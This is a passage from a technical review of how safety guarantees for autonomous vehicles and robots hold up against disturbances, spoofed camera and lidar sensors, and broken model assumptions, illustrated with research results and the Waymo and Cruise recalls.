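| Disturbance observer | The disturbance changes no faster than a known rate | An intruder suddenly adds false steering |
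| Distributional set | The true probabilities are close to a reference model | A driver always refuses to let the car merge |
| Explicitly modelled adversary | The designer knows what the opponent can do | An attacker tampers with the brakes, but the model covers only other drivers |
| Sampling from an unknown distribution | New disturbances are independent draws from the same distribution as the old ones | The first icy morning after a summer of data |

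A disturbance observer continually estimates the current disturbance from the difference between predicted and measured motion, instead of assuming the worst. *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2022) adds such an observer to a safety filter. The paper assumes known limits on the disturbance's size and on how quickly the disturbance varies from state to state. The estimation error then has a calculable limit, which shrinks as the observer updates more often.

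Suppose a designer allows for braking losses of up to 4 m/s² and uses h = s − v²/4, so the boundary at 20 m/s is 100 metres from the obstacle. At that speed and a gap of 110 metres, a filter that assumes the full loss requires braking of at least 5 m/s². If the observer shows that the loss is at most 0.1 m/s², the filter requires only 1.1 m/s².

However, the boundary stays at 100 metres, because the proof by Cheng and colleagues still requires that the vehicle could cope with the full assumed disturbance plus an allowance for estimation error. The observer therefore prevents unnecessary braking but does not make more states safe. It also needs the disturbance to vary gradually, but the edge of an ice patch is abrupt.

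Cheng and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot on slippery ground. With the observer, the robot never violated its safety limits during training, whereas with a filter based on Gaussian processes, it violated them early on. Cheng and colleagues point out that the Gaussian process method calculated its error range incorrectly and could make it too small, which weakens the comparison. They also found their own theoretical error limit too cautious and suggest replacing it with one estimated in simulation, which would make their filter more practical but weaken the proof.

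Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, combine a neural network that learns the model's persistent errors, such as those caused by skidding, with an observer that handles rapid changes, such as wind. They tested the method on a physical one-tenth-scale car, which drove back and forth in a 4.2-metre square around a hazard in the middle.

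| Safety filter on the small car | Average safety violations | Average time per trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146.1 | 5.42 s |
| Learned model only | 7.33 | 3.42 s |
| Observer only | 2.60 | 3.47 s |
| Both | 2.07 | 3.37 s |

The filters greatly reduced the number of violations without slowing the car. The observer contributed most of the improvement over the learned model, and the difference between 2.60 and 2.07 is too small to say much about the combination. Even the best filter did not eliminate violations, possibly because its safety condition, as Kalaria and colleagues write it, uses the estimated disturbance without subtracting a margin for estimation error.

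Distributional sets address a different error, in which the model's probabilities are wrong. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning trains a policy against the worst distribution within a given distance of a reference model. Suppose the reference model predicts that 1 per cent of drivers will refuse to let the ego vehicle merge, and the set allows this figure to be wrong by up to 2 percentage points. The policy is trained for refusals in up to 3 per cent of merges, but not for a driver who has decided to block the car and refuses every time.

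A fixed set can capture such drivers if it is large enough to include certain refusal, although Ganguly and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the drivers' behaviour depends on the policy. But a set that large gives up most of the benefit of using probabilities, and it can make the car too cautious. In the reversed-steering example, driving straight is safe, but a set that includes physically impossible turns makes it look dangerous. *Modeling Latent Disturbances* uses conformal prediction to keep the set close to the movements in its training data. This cut the failure rate on a robot arm from 44 to 13 per cent, but an adversary need not behave like anything in the training data.

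Ganguly and colleagues instead include the opponent in the equations of motion, so the next state depends on the car's action, the opponent's action and random noise. Their algorithm learns these equations from experience while choosing a policy for the car and a harmful policy for the opponent. The opponent who most delays the car, perhaps by blocking a merge, may not be the one who most endangers it, perhaps by swerving into it. Standard methods that combine reward and safety into one score can miss this difference, so Ganguly and colleagues impose a separate, heavy penalty whenever the policy falls short of its safety requirement.

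This remedy addresses a strategic driver more directly than the others, but its guarantee is weak for a car on the road. The average safety violation per training episode approaches zero, but the total can keep growing. If the total grew with the square root of the number of episodes, for example, it would be 10 units after 100 episodes and 100 units after 10,000, while the average would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The safety requirement also applies to an expected total over each episode, so it does not rule out individual collisions.

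These limitations matter less in a simulator, where violations are harmless and the algorithm can control the opponent. The theorem still requires the opponent's policy to vary smoothly with the situation, so it does not cover a driver who abruptly switches from yielding to blocking.

Sampling-based guarantees don't require a known disturbance distribution. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) start from a known model of motion and recorded disturbances. They look for a barrier function that works for all the recorded disturbances, then use statistical learning theory to bound how often it could fail for new ones. The result is a guarantee, with a chosen confidence over the recorded samples, that the system stays safe for a fixed number of steps with at least a stated probability.

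In a simplified calculation, if a barrier function chosen in advance works for all M independent disturbance samples, then with 95 per cent confidence it fails for at most about 3/M of new disturbances. Keeping the risk of any failure in an hour of driving (36,000 steps) below 1 per cent would therefore take about 11 million samples. Wu and colleagues fit the barrier function to the samples, which generally requires even more of them.

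A car that records ten measurements a second would collect 11 million in 300 hours, but consecutive measurements are not independent, which is also a problem in conformal calibration. The measurements would need to come from many separate roads, vehicles and weather conditions, and even then they would not represent an attacker who chooses a disturbance after studying the filter.

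## When the measurements themselves are false

The guarantee of Pek and Althoff's safety layer holds even when a forecast is false, but a false measurement can break it. The layer then computes every movement the hatchback could make from the wrong starting point, and checks the fallback manoeuvre against the resulting wrong positions. RSS has the same weakness. Weast argues that only a sensing failure can lead to a crash if other road users stay within RSS's assumed limits and no vehicle breaks down.

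In the stopping example, the ego vehicle travels at 20 metres per second and its filter brakes fully when the obstacle is 40 metres away. If the sensors overstate the distance by 20 metres, the filter starts braking with only 20 metres left. Even on a level road, where the car slows at 6 m/s², it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 20), or about 12.6 metres per second (46 km/h).

### Attacks on cameras and lidar

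Stereo cameras estimate distance by comparing the images from two cameras mounted side by side, and simple repeating patterns can confuse this comparison. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) shows that, with the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, an obstacle could be made to appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. The paper reports similar weaknesses in a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar.

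The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it look closer. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In the simulator CARLA, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h. The braking test shows that the attack can cause unnecessary braking, but it does not test whether making an obstacle look too far away can cause a collision.

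Weast argues that unnecessary braking won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, though he says people often follow too closely. Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo-camera research, points out that the error can occur without an attacker, for example when a camera faces a fence with regular stripes.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested whether lidar attacks work at road speeds. Earlier physical tests had used vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less. Against a vehicle driving at 60 km/h, their attack hid objects at least 96 per cent of the time, and it kept working down to 20 metres, which they take as the braking distance. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 23 metres to stop from that speed, so it would detect the object too late. They also attacked a car controlled by Autoware software, which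 failed to detect an SUV-sized object and crashed into a mock parked car.

An attacker can also falsify the ego vehicle's estimate of its position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports real-world tests on ground vehicles in which a lidar attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three popular localisation algorithms. A planner given such a position could apply the traffic rules for the wrong lane, even if the distance to every other car was measured correctly.

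### When the size of the error has a known limit

If designers know how large the measurement error can be, they can build it into the safety filter. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proposes a way to do this. A measurement-robust barrier function applies the usual limit on how fast h may fall, but at every state x that the car could be in, given its estimate x̂ and a largest error ε:

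ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) for every x within ε of x̂

The filter cannot check infinitely many states one by one. Instead, it evaluates the condition at the estimate and subtracts a correction that grows with the error:

ḣ(x̂, u) − (a + b|u|)ε ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The constants a and b describe how quickly the terms in the condition can change from one state to another. The correction includes the size of the control u because the same steering or braking can affect safety differently in different states.

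Suppose the range reading in the stopping example can be wrong by up to 4 metres. At a reading of 52 metres, the true gap may be only 48, so the filter requires braking of 4 m/s² instead of 3. Full braking starts at a reading of 44 metres instead of 40. If the true speed can also be 1 m/s higher than the measured 20, full braking has to start at a reading of about 48 metres. When the readings are correct, the car brakes earlier than necessary.

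Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the method on a Segway that estimated its position with a camera. It drove at 1 metre per second towards a line it was not allowed to cross. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed on the safe side while the real Segway crossed the line. With a robust filter that allowed for errors of up to 0.4 metres, both the estimate and the Segway stayed on the safe side. The researchers had chosen this limit by comparing the camera's estimates with more accurate measurements, so the test didn't include errors larger than the limit.

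Larger errors make the filter more cautious and can make it impossible to find a suitable barrier function. If the vehicle could be slightly left or slightly right of the centre of an obstacle straight ahead, the best direction to steer depends on which side it is on. A filter that needs one action to be safe in both cases may slow down or stop.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several filters on a simulated quadcopter. The table gives results from 1,000 runs per filter at the larger of two reported error settings.

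| Filter | Unsafe runs | Safe, but out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% |
| Corrections at the estimate, best of three filters | 3.8% | 0% |
| One action safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% |
| Rober and colleagues' filter | 0% | 0% |

The filter assumes the worst case for how the safety margin changes on its own, but evaluates the effect of steering only at the estimated state. This avoids the indecision but leaves a gap in the proof. Checking the chosen action can close the gap, but the guarantee applies only when the check passes.

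A faster version uses a neural network and has no guarantee. On a four-legged robot with a deliberately biased position estimate, it avoided collisions in all ten trials, compared with seven out of ten for an ordinary filter. With only ten trials, its true failure rate could still be about one in four.

The hardest part of guaranteeing safety under attack is finding a valid limit on the measurement error. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates one while the vehicle is moving. It assumes that an attacker can change each pixel of the camera image by at most a fixed amount. Verification software then bounds the positions the neural network could have reported for any image within that limit. The filter adds the network's ordinary error to these bounds and chooses an action based on all the resulting states.

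In a simulation, an attack steered an unprotected taxiing aircraft off the runway, but the filter kept the aircraft on the runway. Each step took about 0.03 seconds. The method usefully links the size of an attack to a safety proof, but the images had only 8 × 16 pixels and the proof covers only systems with a single control. When Rober and colleagues later tried the method on obstacle avoidance, which violates its assumptions, there were collisions and the method often ran out of time. A striped pattern on a real car can also change pixels by far more than a small fixed amount.

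### When only some sensors are false

A designer who cannot limit how wrong an attacked sensor can be may still be able to limit how many sensors an attacker can reach. Suppose that at most one of a car's three distance sensors is false, and that correct readings are accurate to within 1 metre. If the sensors measure the distance to an obstacle as 40, 41 and 25 metres, the 25-metre reading must be false, because if it were correct, the other two would both be false. The car can therefore plan for 40 metres.

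If the car has only two readings, 40 and 25 metres, and one may be false, either could be correct, so the car must plan for 25 metres. On the worst slope in the stopping example, it can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at 15.8 metres per second or less. If the obstacle is really 40 metres away, the attacker has made the car slow down unnecessarily but has not made it hit the obstacle.

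Secure safety filters apply the same reasoning to a complete vehicle. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, let an attacker know everything about the system and send any false values, but from at most s of its p sensors. The filter works as follows:

1. It considers every group of p − s sensors in turn.
2. It uses the vehicle's equations of motion to find a state that would explain the group's recent readings.
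3. If no such state exists, it rejects the group, because at least one sensor in it must be false.
4. It chooses an action that is safe for all the remaining states.

The recent history of measurements helps detect false ones because a sudden 15-metre jump in range may not fit any possible movement. But a careful attacker can avoid such jumps and produce a false history that looks consistent.

The method requires redundancy. Without measurement noise, only finitely many states remain possible if the vehicle could still determine its state after losing any s sensors, and only the true state remains if it could do so after losing any 2s. This is because any p − s of the p sensors that agree on a state include at most s false ones, so at least p − 2s are correct. Those correct sensors are enough to determine the state, so it must be the true one. If each sensor measures the distance directly,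 identifying the true distance takes three sensors when one is attacked and five when two are.

A car may not need this much redundancy for its whole state. To stop before an obstacle, it needs to know its speed and its distance from the obstacle, but not its position on the map. For radio networks, *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a monitor that switches to a fallback is safe against q false sensors exactly when the 2q condition holds for the quantities that matter for safety.

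Checking every group can take too long. With 20 sensors and up to five of them under attack, there are 15,504 groups. Tan, Ong and colleagues avoid this in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) by calculating a cautious bound on the safety condition without finding all the possible states. Their filter runs faster but restricts the vehicle more.

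The guarantee also requires a single action that is safe in every possible state. In the lane-keeping example, suppose one sensor places the car 0.5 metres left of centre and another places it 0.5 metres right. Sideways pushes can move it another 0.1 metres, so the car needs to steer right if the first sensor is correct and left if the second is, and no action is safe in both cases.

### The drone tests

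In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested their filter on a drone that had to stay inside a square 6 metres wide. The drone received two sets of position and velocity readings, and the researchers falsified one position reading by fixing it at 2.5 metres, adding random noise, multiplying it by 0.25, or shifting it by 1.5 metres.

With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square in every case except the one with noise. Once the secure filter was on, the drone returned and stayed inside. After the shift attack, it flew more cautiously on one side of the square, as the theory predicts when the filter must allow for two possible positions.

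The calculation worked on a real aircraft in the tests, but the attack was easier to handle than a physical one. The researchers altered the data in software, and the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, whereas two real sensors would disagree slightly even without an attack. The proof also covers only one false reading out of eight, not an attacker who controls a whole unit. When the filter found no safe action, it commanded the drone to stop and hover, which a car at speed cannot do.

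### Small errors in every sensor

An attacker who tampers with every sensor leaves no correct readings for comparison, but may still want to avoid setting off an alarm. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that predicts each reading and raises an alarm when the actual reading differs too much from the prediction. The attacker keeps every difference just below the alarm threshold.

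In their numerical example, the largest estimation error is 1.22 in normal operation and could reach 19.37 under attack. About 5 of the 19.37 comes from ordinary disturbances that true readings would correct, and the rest comes from the false readings. Under attack, a safety filter that allowed for an error of 1.22 let the system enter an unsafe state. A filter that allowed for 19.37 kept it safe, but with a margin about 16 times as large.

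A lower alarm threshold reduces how much an attacker can falsify the measurements without being detected, but it can cause false alarms. In this example, even a threshold close to zero would not bring the error bound under attack down to 1.22. Designers can also make the estimator rely less on its sensors, but this usually makes it less accurate in normal operation.

The result is worse for a car's position. Stafström and colleagues can bound the error under attack only if the system's own dynamics make old errors fade. Nothing returns a car to its previous position, so errors in its estimated position can accumulate. If false readings shift the estimate by 2 centimetres ten times a second, the estimate is 12 metres wrong after a minute.

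### One trick can fool several sensors

The limit of s false sensors is useful only if an attacker has to defeat each sensor separately. Suppose the readings of 40 and 41 metres come from two stereo cameras facing the same striped pattern, while a radar correctly measures 25 metres. The voting rule then rejects the only correct reading. The car plans as if the obstacle were 40 metres away, and at 20 metres per second it hits the obstacle even if it brakes at once.

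The designer had allowed for one false sensor, but the attacker used a single pattern to make two sensors false. Designers should therefore count how many sensors a single trick can affect, and treat two cameras with the same weakness as one sensor. Using different kinds of sensor helps, since visual stripes should not mislead a radar, but it doesn't rule out coordinated attacks. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes one that combines known methods of deceiving cameras and lidar.

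The car could instead always plan for the shortest of the three distances. As long as one sensor is correct, the car won't overestimate the distance to an obstacle. But one sensor that falsely detects something close could make the car brake hard in traffic.

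## Noticing a broken assumption and falling back

The drone retreated from the fan because its software compared the flight model with measurements during the flight. This kind of software is called a runtime monitor. It tests a guarantee's assumptions while the vehicle is moving, so that the vehicle can switch to a more cautious plan when one fails.

The argument for relying on a monitor has three premises:

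1. A broken assumption changes something the car can measure.
2. The monitor detects the change early enough for the car to respond.
3. At that moment a safe fallback still exists, and it does not depend on the broken assumption.

If all three hold, the car can stay safe after the original guarantee has failed. An adversary has to defeat only one of them.

### Seeing the breach in time

Some breaches can't be measured until it is too late. Weak brakes can be detected only when the car brakes, and a patch of ice may go undetected until the wheels reach it. An adversary can also behave in ways that look normal. For example, an attacker who knows that a detector looks for frequent changes in acceleration could try to avoid making them.

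A monitor can look for small errors that add up. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats a breach as a change, at an unknown moment, in the distribution of the predictor's errors. The monitor keeps a running score S and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. As a simple example, suppose errors average 0.5 metres in normal traffic and the designer wants to detect a rise to 1 metre. After each check, the score becomes

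next S = max(0, S + error − 0.75)

In normal traffic the score tends to fall back to zero. If the average error rises to 1 metre, the score climbs by about 0.25 per check and reaches a threshold of 1 after about four checks. An attacker can keep the score from climbing by holding the average error at 0.7 metres. Alternatively, the attacker can wait until the decisive moment and cause a single error of 1.7 metres, which raises the score from zero to 0.95 without setting off an alarm. A lower threshold would catch that single error, but ordinary bad forecasts would then set off more false alarms.

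At 20 m/s, a detection delay of 0.5 seconds reduces the margin by 10 metres. If the car in the stopping example starts braking 30 metres from the obstacle instead of 40, it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on the worst permitted slope.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor for out-of-distribution (OOD) conditions, meaning those unlike the training data. The monitor has proven limits on delay and false alarms, and it works without advance knowledge of what the errors will look like after conditions change. It is useful for handling snow or an unfamiliar city, but less so against an opponent who studies the monitor and then chooses each error, because the theory describes a shift from one distribution to another.

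### Keeping a fallback available

A fallback that was safe a second ago may not be safe now. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that lands when its camera software becomes unreliable. If it lands immediately, it may come down in a tree or on a road.

Their planner therefore computes both a mission plan and a backup plan at every step. The backup plan uses only measurements that do not depend on the camera software, and it reaches a recovery set within a fixed number of steps. A recovery set contains states in which the vehicle can stay safe without the failed component, such as standing in an empty field. The planner changes the mission plan only as much as needed to ensure that a backup plan always exists. Pek and Althoff's fail-safe planning applies the same principle to cars.

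The designer must choose how much perception error the mission plan should tolerate. A large tolerance makes the vehicle cautious all the time, and a small one triggers the fallback more often. The proof also assumes that the remaining measurements are always accurate, but an attacker may be able to corrupt them. To calibrate the monitor, the designer needs recorded perception failures, which do not exist for an attack nobody has tried.

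*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that fallback control restores safety after a monitor detects a violation, but the theorem assumes that the fallback has returned the vehicle to a state where the model applies.

For a car, the recovery state is usually a standstill, which can itself be dangerous. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver stuck behind two of them at a junction for 50 minutes. A stopped car is mostly a nuisance on a city street, but it is more dangerous on a motorway. If a driver at 30 m/s comes round a bend, sees a stopped car 80 metres ahead, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², she hits it at about 22 m/s (79 km/h).

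### Switching when the forecasts disagree

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, built a controller that uses its forecasts only while ten small neural networks agree. Each network predicts a pedestrian's next position from the previous 14. Their predictions lie close together on familiar movements and tend to spread out on unfamiliar ones. Conformal prediction sets the largest acceptable spread, here the 97th smallest of 100 calibration values. The car avoids the average forecast while the spread is below that threshold, but when the spread exceeds it, the car avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 m/s. The controller repeats the check about five times a second.

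In the simulations, a car travelling at 10 m/s approached a pedestrian about 40 metres ahead. In ten runs, the pedestrian followed a recorded path. In another ten, he behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car to force a collision, a behaviour the researchers call "insurance fraud".

| Controller | Got past the normal pedestrian | Collisions with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | 70% of runs | Yes |
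| Lindemann and colleagues' conformal planner | 60% | Yes |
| Switching controller | 60% | None |
| Reachable sets only | Never reached its goal | None |

The switching controller clearly did best overall, but the attack was fairly easy to defend against. The monitor missed it in 20 of 230 checks, and all 20 misses came in the first two checks after the pedestrian turned toward the car. Detection took roughly half a second. The car and pedestrian were closing at up to 14.5 m/s, so the delay used up about 7 of the roughly 27 metres between them. If the pedestrian had waited until the car was 10 metres away, the same delay would have left about 3 metres.

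The proof limits only false alarms, to about 4 per cent of checks, and does not cover missed attacks or late detection. The measured false alarm rate was 4.4 per cent, or about one every five seconds. False alarms this frequent are tolerable because the fallback is a more cautious plan rather than an emergency stop, and the car returns to normal driving once the networks agree again. But the controller does not reserve room for the fallback while it relies on the forecasts, so the third premise is unproved too.

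An attacker might also find a path on which all ten networks make the same mistake. Contreras and colleagues did not test this, but it seems feasible because the networks share a design and training data, and attacks on one predictor often work on others.

### Adapting the shield

A vehicle can also respond to a broken assumption by updating its model. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this for simulated robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity change from one episode to the next. The controller does not receive the new values. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of several pretrained networks g₁ to gₖ:

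predicted next state = b₁·g₁(state, action) + … + bₖ·gₖ(state, action)

It finds the weights b by fitting them to the robot's recent movements. A slippery floor therefore produces different weights without any retraining.

The shield, a kind of safety filter, activates when the robot is near a hazard. It samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and subtracts a margin for prediction error from the predicted clearance. Adaptive conformal prediction sets this margin, with a target failure rate of 2 per cent. The shield then picks one of the actions that still appear safe, or the least unsafe one if none do.

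In tests with hidden values outside the training range, the full method balanced safety and task performance better than six existing algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true values. The shield was active in 7 to 29 per cent of steps, and the controller took 5 to 45 per cent longer to run.

These results are impressive for robots that can turn or stop quickly, but the theorem offers a car very little. If prediction errors stay within the margin with probability 1 − δ, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

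δ + ε(1 − δ)

where ε allows for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. Even with ε = 0 and δ = 0.02, a car making ten decisions a second could have 720 unsafe steps an hour. The shield typically looks only one or two steps ahead, whereas the car in the stopping example must start braking 40 metres before the obstacle. Kwon and colleagues themselves warn of "false confidence" when conditions differ too much from the data behind the model.

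### Learning the bounds on the road

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* uses online learning to estimate how other cars may accelerate. The planner starts by assuming that each surrounding car speeds up or brakes at no more than about 0.2 m/s² and accelerates sideways at no more than 0.1 m/s². These limits are deliberately too small. Whenever a car exceeds either one, the planner enlarges that car's set of possible accelerations to include the new value and recomputes the car's reachable set.

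At each step the planner optimises two four-second trajectories together. The first avoids the positions the other cars would reach at constant velocity, and the second avoids their whole reachable sets. Both share the first 0.4 seconds, so the ego vehicle can start on the first, more efficient trajectory and still switch to the second, more cautious one.

The researchers simulated a recorded motorway scene in which a car changes lanes in stages and then cuts in abruptly. Their planner had no collisions and averaged 19.31 m/s. A version that assumed accelerations of up to 3 m/s² from the start also had no collisions, but averaged 15.75 m/s. A version without reachable sets collided in 27 per cent of runs. The gain in speed is large, but it was measured on 33 variations of a single scene. A planner with a true collision rate of almost 9 per cent could complete 33 runs without a collision.

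*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* presents a method that learns bounds on the disturbances acting on a vehicle. The paper tested it on a small drone flying through an artificial canyon, where air thrown back from the walls pushed the drone about. The software used recent states, controls and disturbances to predict the mean and standard deviation of the coming disturbances, and set the bounds three standard deviations either side of the mean. It allowed an action only if every state that could follow was clear of the walls and the drone could return from that state to its present one. Otherwise, a conventional controller took over.

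Over five flights, the software classified 63.1 per cent of the learning controller's actions in the canyon as safe, compared with 24.99 per cent under fixed worst-case bounds. This gave the controller far more freedom to practise. But the higher percentage does not measure safety, because it depends on the software's own tighter bounds and would also rise if those bounds were too tight.

### An opponent who behaves quietly first

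If a planner tightens its bounds after calm behaviour, an opponent can drive calmly and then swerve. Suppose the hatchback's driver holds a steady line while the ego vehicle overtakes, with 1.7 metres between the two cars. If the planner assumes that the hatchback's sideways acceleration stays below 0.1 m/s², the hatchback's reachable set spreads only 0.2 metres towards the ego vehicle in two seconds. If the driver then swerves at 3 m/s², he closes the gap in about 1.1 seconds. The planner can detect the swerve and enlarge the set almost at once, but by then there may be no trajectory that avoids it.

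The four methods have different proofs, and none covers this opponent:

| Method | Effect of quiet behaviour | Why the proof does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble switching | The car keeps using its forecasts | It limits false alarms, not missed attacks |
| Adaptive shield | The error margin can shrink | It assumes errors stay within the margin at the stated rate |
| Contingency planning | The reachable set stays small | It assumes nobody leaves the learned set |
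| Drone bounds | The disturbance bounds tighten | It relies on predictable disturbances, not a sudden push by a person |

The contingency planner could start with the worst-case set instead, which would restore the protection but give up the extra speed.

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) deals with the problem directly. In its main example, a car does not know whether the person crossing ahead is a pedestrian or a faster Segway rider. The car assigns a probability to each type, updates it after every movement, and stops guarding against a type whose probability falls below 20 per cent. If the two types start out equally likely and each slow movement is twice as likely from a pedestrian as from a Segway rider, three slow movements are enough to reduce the probability of a Segway rider to 11 per cent.

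Hu and colleagues compute the value V using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability over both the car's beliefs and everyone's positions. The imaginary opponent can therefore move to mislead the car, and the safe policy allows for a discarded type becoming likely again. In one simulation, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements to stay ambiguous. The car steered left, which drew the person into a movement only a pedestrian would make, and then passed safely on the other side.

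The proof covers an opponent who behaves quietly at first, provided he never acts in a way that only a discarded type could. Hu and colleagues tested both cases in 1,000 simulated crossings per policy, using a simplified model that they could solve accurately.

| Policy guards against | Failures, condition holds | Failures, condition broken | Average time, condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
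| Every type above 20% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| Every type at all times | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |
| Deception, with the 20% threshold | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |

Results were worse with a more detailed model, which required neural networks to approximate V. Against a trained adversary that ignored the condition, Hu and colleagues' policy failed in 36.4 per cent of trials. The policy that guarded against every type failed in 8.1 per cent, but completed the crossing in only about 16 per cent. Neither policy has a formal guarantee when V is approximated.

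### Monitoring or a larger set

A planner that assumes a larger disturbance set doesn't have to detect a broken assumption, so there is no delay, and an opponent gains nothing by behaving quietly. However, the car must always drive more cautiously, which adds 1.5 seconds per crossing in the example in the table above. Some disturbance sets are also too large for any controller to withstand, such as sideways pushes of 0.3 metres per step in the lane-keeping example. A monitor might at least warn the car to slow down or leave the road before the pushes grow that large.

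When a planner can either assume the worst case or test for it, the choice depends on how quickly a broken assumption causes harm. The car that might lose 2 m/s² of braking can need 50 metres to stop, so a half-second brake test would have to begin 60 metres from the obstacle. It is better to assume the greater loss than to test the brakes that late. But if the car tests its brakes at the start of the journey, it needs to allow the longer stopping distance only if they are weak.

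Monitoring is therefore better for changes that develop slowly compared with the car's response, such as brake wear, a heavy load or gathering fog. The larger set is better for an ice patch, a swerve, or anything else that can cause a collision before the fallback takes effect, and especially for anything an opponent can time. A planner can combine the two by using learned bounds for its preferred trajectory and the full assumed limits for its fallback. The fallback then stays just as cautious no matter how long the hatchback's driver behaves well.

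## How real traffic departs from the assumptions

The assumptions behind a guarantee can fail in ordinary traffic, even without an adversary. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove straight ahead in a centre turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane on its right. A Waymo robotaxi approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup.

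### Two recalls for wrong predictions

Waymo described two collisions with a towed pickup in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The pickup's rearmost wheels pointed to one side, so it stayed at an angle instead of following in line behind the tow truck. Waymo's software could wrongly predict the motion of a pickup in that position. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds, and nobody was hurt. The recall covered 444 vehicles, but none had to go to a workshop because Waymo had finished updating their software five weeks before it filed the report.

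The robotaxi company Cruise recalled 300 of its driving systems in April 2023 because its software had wrongly predicted how a bus would move. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March. The car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section with it, so the car braked too late.

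A planner that checked its path against reachable sets should have avoided the bus, because those sets include hard braking whatever the forecast.

The pickup is a harder case. A set that allows acceleration in every direction would contain a vehicle travelling at an angle. But if the designer narrows the set by assuming that vehicles keep to their lanes, or move the way they face, the set could exclude the space the pickup was about to occupy. Pek and colleagues drop an assumption for any road user who visibly breaks it. That rule would help because the pickup was already across two lanes when each robotaxi approached.

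A probabilistic guarantee permits some wrong forecasts, so neither company's collisions would contradict one. But the Cruise fault shows how quickly a software update can invalidate such a guarantee. The fault came with a release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision, so a margin calibrated on the previous release would not have covered it.

### Cars that fail together

The two Phoenix collisions were not independent. The second robotaxi had the same defect as the first and met the same pickup in much the same position, so it was likely to make the same mistake. Waymo reported that all the recalled vehicles had the defect.

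Shared software leaves the average number of failures unchanged but makes them happen at the same time. If each of 444 cars fails independently on 1 per cent of days, about four fail on a typical day. If they always fail together, none fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 444 fail on the remaining day. The risk to each car is the same in both cases, but the effect on a city would be very different.

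The same applies to conformal margins. If a calibration set happens to produce a margin that is too small, and a company installs that margin in every car, the whole fleet is underprotected.

Waymo called the Phoenix configuration exceptionally rare. Its rarity makes chance encounters unlikely, but doesn't stop someone from arranging the configuration on purpose. Before the update, anyone who knew about the fault could have towed a pickup at that angle past one robotaxi after another. An attacker who finds a path or pattern that misleads one car can reuse it against every car with the same software.

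Shared software also makes errors much faster to fix. Waymo began updating its fleet nine days after the collisions, and Cruise updated all its cars within two days. No comparable method exists to correct a mistake that thousands of human drivers make.

### How often drivers exceed the assumed limits

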